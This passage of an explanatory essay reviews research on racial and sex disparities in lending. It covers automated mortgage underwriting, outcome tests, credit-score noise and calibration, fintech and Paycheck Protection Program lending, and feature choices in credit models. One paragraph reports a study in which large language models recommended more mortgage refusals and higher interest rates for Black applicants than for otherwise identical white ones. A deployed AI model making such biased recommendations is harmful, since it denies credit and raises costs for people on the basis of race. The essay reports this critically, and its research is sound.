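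Refusal rates also don't count applicants who drop out. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) covers 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. They found that Black applicants were 41% more likely than white applicants to have incomplete applications, after adjusting for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood. According to the data firm iEmergent (2026), about 40% of applications from white borrowers in 2025 and over 50% of those from Black borrowers did not lead to a loan.

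Lenders use software recommendations in most of these decisions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each run an automated underwriting system, and so does the FHA. The systems predict default from facts such as credit history, debts and savings, and are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. A human underwriter makes the final decision and can overrule the software.

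Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, measured how much of the gap these recommendations explain. They used confidential HMDA data on nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants; the unrounded rates differ by about 9 percentage points. The table shows how much more often lenders refused minority applicants than white ones, in percentage points.

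| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 3.1 |
| Those with the same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Those who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, at the same lender | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. That is only about half of the actual gap, because underwriters often overrule the software. They approve some applicants it would refuse, which narrows the gap, but they also refuse some it would accept, and they do this more often to Black applicants than to white ones.

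The remaining 2 points could reflect discrimination or facts missing from the data, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of such missing facts. Among applicants who looked the same in the data, the software recommended refusing Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white ones. The software isn't given applicants' race, so this gap must come from other information it used.

Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that refused more white applicants than recorded risk would predict had larger unexplained racial gaps in refusals, while the most lenient lenders had almost none. They interpret this as strict lenders applying tougher standards to facts missing from the data. But biased lenders could produce the same pattern. If every lender refused Black applicants 20% more often than comparable white applicants, the gap would be 1 percentage point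 at a lender that refused 5% of white applicants and 4 points at one that refused 20%. The stricter lenders' loans also performed better than expected, which favours Bhutta and colleagues' explanation.

The 2-point figure measures how differently lenders treat people with the same recorded risk. It can't show whether the credit scores and default models are fair, because the comparison takes them as given.

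Studies that use public data find much larger unexplained gaps. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2026, covers over 30 million applications to buy homes from 2018 to 2024. It finds that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused after adjusting for finances and lender, and that observed characteristics explain at most 41% of the gap. But the public data omit credit scores, and in the confidential data Black applicants' average score was more than 40 points below white applicants'. This omission probably explains much of the difference between 7.8 percentage points and 2.

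The St. Louis study also shows how a cut-off on a single feature affects refusals. The refusal rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points when an applicant's debt payments reach 50% of income. When interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, monthly payments rose too, and the overall refusal rate increased from 12.2% to 15.7%. Black and Hispanic applicants have higher debt ratios on average, so a rise in interest rates could widen the gap without any lender changing its model.

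Prices are easier to compare in one respect, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the risk of default and charge lenders for it according to credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers who are alike on both should therefore cost the lender the same. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this rule and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly more than others with equivalent risk. They estimated that this cost minority borrowers, including those with FHA loans, over $450 million a year.

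Automation did not consistently reduce the price gap. Fintech lenders, which take applications online and automate much of the process, had similar price gaps to other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. An earlier version of the paper, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), reported a 40% smaller price gap for fintech lenders and no discrimination in their approvals, although its approval data lacked credit scores.

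The price gap could partly reflect borrowers' choices, since some pay "discount points" upfront for a lower rate. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found that interest rates were higher by an unexplained 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers. These small differences add $1 to $2 a month to payments on a $200,000 loan.

### Judging decisions by how the loans turn out

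Adjusting for risk never fully settles whether a lender discriminates, because the lender may have known something the researchers don't. The outcome test uses how loans turned out after the decision. If a lender demands more of group B than of group A, the applicants it only just accepts from group B, its marginal borrowers, should be safer than those from group A.

The usual mistake is to compare the default rates of all borrowers instead of marginal ones. In the earlier example with four cut-offs, a lender that applies the 15% cut-off to everybody looks lenient towards group B, because 5.6% of group B's approved applicants default, against 3.9% of group A's. The rates differ because more of group B's approved applicants are close to the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

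Comparing averages can even hide discrimination. Suppose half of the applicants in the example's 10% band have a true PD of 8% and the other half 12%. The lender approves everyone in the band from group A but only the safer half from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PD of the riskiest people approved | 12% | 8% |
| Default rate of everyone approved | 3.9% | 4.2% |

The lender holds group B to a stricter standard, yet group B's borrowers still default more often on average.

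To identify marginal borrowers, researchers need something that changes who gets a loan without changing who applies. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to its loan officers at random. A strict officer approves 60 of every 100, and a lenient one would approve the same 60 and ten more. If the strict officer's loans earn £6,000 in total and the lenient officer's earn £6,300, the ten marginal loans earn an average of £30 each. If the same calculation for immigrants gives £100 each, the lender is refusing immigrants who would be more profitable than some of the non-immigrants it accepts.

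In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues applied this approach to a high-cost UK lender that assigned loan officers to applicants almost at random. They found that the officers were biased against immigrants and older applicants when decisions were measured by long-run profit, but not when they were measured by the short-run results the lender used to evaluate its officers. The bias therefore seems to have come from the incentives the lender gave its officers rather than from dislike of either group.

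In a 2018 version of the paper, Dobbie and colleagues calculated that a machine-learning rule based on predicted long-run profit could raise profit and remove the bias, though this was a simulation and the lender was unusual. The same software trained on the short-run results would probably have repeated the officers' decisions. A model's builders also choose what it predicts, and default within 12 months may be a poor guide to the profit on a three-year loan.

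Even a properly conducted outcome test misses some kinds of discrimination. A lender would pass if it used sex accurately to predict default and then applied the same cut-off to everyone, although it would treat otherwise identical men and women differently. A lender that refused some applicants from group B at random could also pass, because the people it accepted from that group would be no safer than group A's borrowers.

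Inframarginality is less of a problem for prices than for approvals, because every borrower pays a price and researchers don't need to find the marginal ones. *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market* combines US credit records with borrowers' characteristics and finds that, other things being equal, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher but defaulted less. If higher risk explained the higher rates, these borrowers should have defaulted more. Black and Hispanic applicants' approval rates were also 1.5 percentage points lower after adjusting for creditworthiness, but as in the mortgage studies, that figure depends on how well the data capture creditworthiness.

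### When software replaces people

The clearest evidence that automation can reduce a racial gap comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, in which lenders did not need to predict default. The US government set up the programme in 2020 to support small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full, and a fixed formula set the amount. Banks received far more applications than they could process, so they had to decide whom to serve.

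In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) predicted the business owner's race from name and location for 4.2 million loans issued from April 2020 to February 2021. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of fintech lenders' loans, but 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% of loans from small banks. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all loans and 53.6% of loans to Black-owned businesses.

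These figures alone don't show that automation mattered, because Black-owned businesses may simply have applied to different lenders. Howell and colleagues therefore carried out two stronger tests:

- Some small banks started using another company's software to process their applications during the programme. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned businesses was 4.4% beforehand, and it rose by 6 points compared with similar banks that did not automate. After adjusting for the size of the loan and the type and location of the business, the rise was 4.3 points.
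- The online marketplace Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders almost at random. At fintech lenders, Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get a loan. At conventional lenders they were 3.9 points less likely to get one from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone.

Part of the effect came from lower costs, which let automated lenders make smaller loans and serve areas without branches. Black-owned businesses more often needed both. But automation also made more difference in places with more racial hostility, as shown by measures such as racist internet searches and tests of bias. This suggests that some staff had been discriminating.

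The software in this study checked payrolls and paperwork but did not estimate anyone's probability of default, so the results can't show whether a default model would treat groups fairly. They do show that part of a gap between groups can come from who handles an application and how much it costs to process. Changing a model's features or training data would not fix that part.

Replacing the underwriter with a language model could bring back more direct discrimination. Researchers gave several models real mortgage applications from the HMDA data and varied the applicant's race and credit score, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for applicants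 with low credit scores and for risky loans, and appeared in several generations of models from three leading companies.

Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging but not enough to rely on, because the experiment stated each applicant's race. In real use, a model might infer race from a name or address, and the instruction might work less well. The models also had no record of which borrowers had defaulted, so the study measures bias in their advice, not the accuracy of their predictions. A lender would have to repeat the test on the exact model and instructions it planned to use, since a new version could behave differently.

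### Better models or better data

Lenders also know less about some applicants than others. An applicant with one credit card and a year of history has a "thin file". A score based on a thin file contains more noise, meaning chance variation unrelated to the applicant's real risk.

Noise can lead a careful lender to refuse safe people. Suppose applicants in some group have an average PD of 10%, and one applicant's score points to a PD of 4%. If 80% of the variation in scores reflects real risk, the lender's best estimate is 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2%. If only 40% does, the best estimate is 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 7.6%. A lender with a 6% cut-off would approve this applicant in the first case and refuse them in the second. (Noise can work the other way when the average applicant is below the cut-off, because it then helps risky people get loans.)

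Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this noise in VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score. They used the credit records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. To include mortgage applicants whom lenders had refused, they checked whether those applicants later fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. The score's ROC-AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income.

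They then tested whether better modelling could reduce the difference in accuracy between the groups. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9% belonged to a minority. The difference hardly shrank when they trained a separate model for each group, or when they weighted the training data so that the smaller group counted as much as the larger one. Differences in the credit files, including how many loans people had held, for how long, and whether they had defaulted before, explained about half of the difference in accuracy. Most of the remaining difference was among people with no past default on file.

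This is the best available test of group reweighting on realistic credit data, and it suggests that the method helps little when the underlying records are poor. However, it examines the balance between groups, not between defaulters and repayers. It also measures how well the models rank applicants, so it does not show whether reweighting would change error rates at a particular cut-off.

Blattner and Nelson also estimated how much more precise credit scores would narrow the gaps in mortgage approval rates. Banks lend more just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities, and the researchers used these extra loans to estimate the risk of marginal applicants and build a model of approvals. In the model, scores as precise for minority and low-income applicants as for everyone else would cut the gaps by about half. The rest would remain because the groups also differ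 in their actual risk of default. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to refuse. The estimate of "about half" for the gaps is rough because the simulation relies on inferred race and income and assumes a particular distribution for the noise in the scores.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. Their machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used US score, with gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. This result can be consistent with Blattner and Nelson's, since a better model can improve predictions for people with thin files and still be less accurate for them than for people with long files.

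*Algorithmic Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Bono, Croxson and Giles, 2021) used the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from logistic regression to ensembles of machine-learning models. The new models were more accurate, but they neither amplified nor eliminated bias, as measured by accuracy and error rates in each group. Fuster and colleagues' US mortgage study found wider differences in interest rates, so the effect may depend on the market and on whether researchers measure errors or prices. Both studies simulated the switch rather than observing lenders make it.

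Scores can be wrong on average for a group as well as noisy. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score therefore understated Black borrowers' risk relative to that of white borrowers. But among people with the same later repayment record, Black people had received lower scores. These two findings show the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

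The company behind the score had earlier estimated people's race from their zip codes and reported no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it was mainly due to the zip-code method. An audit that estimates race crudely can therefore miss a difference of 14 percentage points.

Adding income to the score would probably not remove the problem, because income and wealth together explain at most 10 to 35% of the differences in missed payments between groups. The most common early delinquencies were unpaid phone, television and utility bills rather than loans. Whether a model counts these bills could therefore affect these groups considerably, though Bakker and colleagues did not test this.

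### Whether a modelling choice caused any of these gaps

None of these studies traces a gap in real lending decisions to resampling or class weights. To do that, researchers would need to know how the lender prepared its training data, which lenders don't publish. Das, Stanton and Wallace, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, find that women and especially minorities are under-represented in mortgage applications from 2009 to 2015, and warn that this can make predictions worse for them. But this is again an imbalance between applicant groups rather than between defaulters and non-defaulters, and HMDA data don't record defaults.

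The evidence on features is stronger. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, come closest to tracing a gap between groups in actual lending to the decision to leave out race and sex as features. They audited 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US fintech platform that used software to decide both approvals and prices. The platform gave them every feature its model used, along with estimates of borrowers' race, based on names and addresses, and sex, based on first names.

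The test compares profit across groups, measured as the yearly return on the money lent. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return.

| Borrowers | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3 to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk justified, and women paid more. The lender sought higher returns from riskier borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and should have been more profitable, so this can't explain the gaps. Differences in how people shopped for loans didn't seem to explain the gaps either.

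The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained boosted trees on the same features. Without race and sex, their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Adding both attributes corrected these errors but raised ROC-AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that selected features by their effect on overall accuracy would have almost no reason to include them. With the corrected model, approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, whose interest rates would also rise by 0.8 points. The result for women is consistent with the earlier simulations in which leaving out sex harmed women.

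The evidence about the platform's own decisions is indirect, because the researchers' model is only a stand-in for the platform's. But they found that, at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made the same errors. The cause is less certain. Leaving out race and sex allowed the errors, but repayment may actually depend on something unrecorded, such as whether relatives can help in an emergency. The test covers only people who received loans, so it can't show whether the platform refused the wrong applicants.

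Regulators and monitors can demand information that researchers can't get. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general objected in particular to the model's use of the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college, saying it put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Such a feature lowers a reliable graduate's score because other people from the same college defaulted. The case was settled, so no court tested how much of the gap between groups the feature had caused.

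The lending platform Upstart also drew criticism for using information about applicants' education, and in 2020 it agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants substantially less often than white applicants, and it looked for alternative models with smaller gaps. In its final report, in 2024, the monitor described an impasse with Upstart over how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still be a reasonable replacement.
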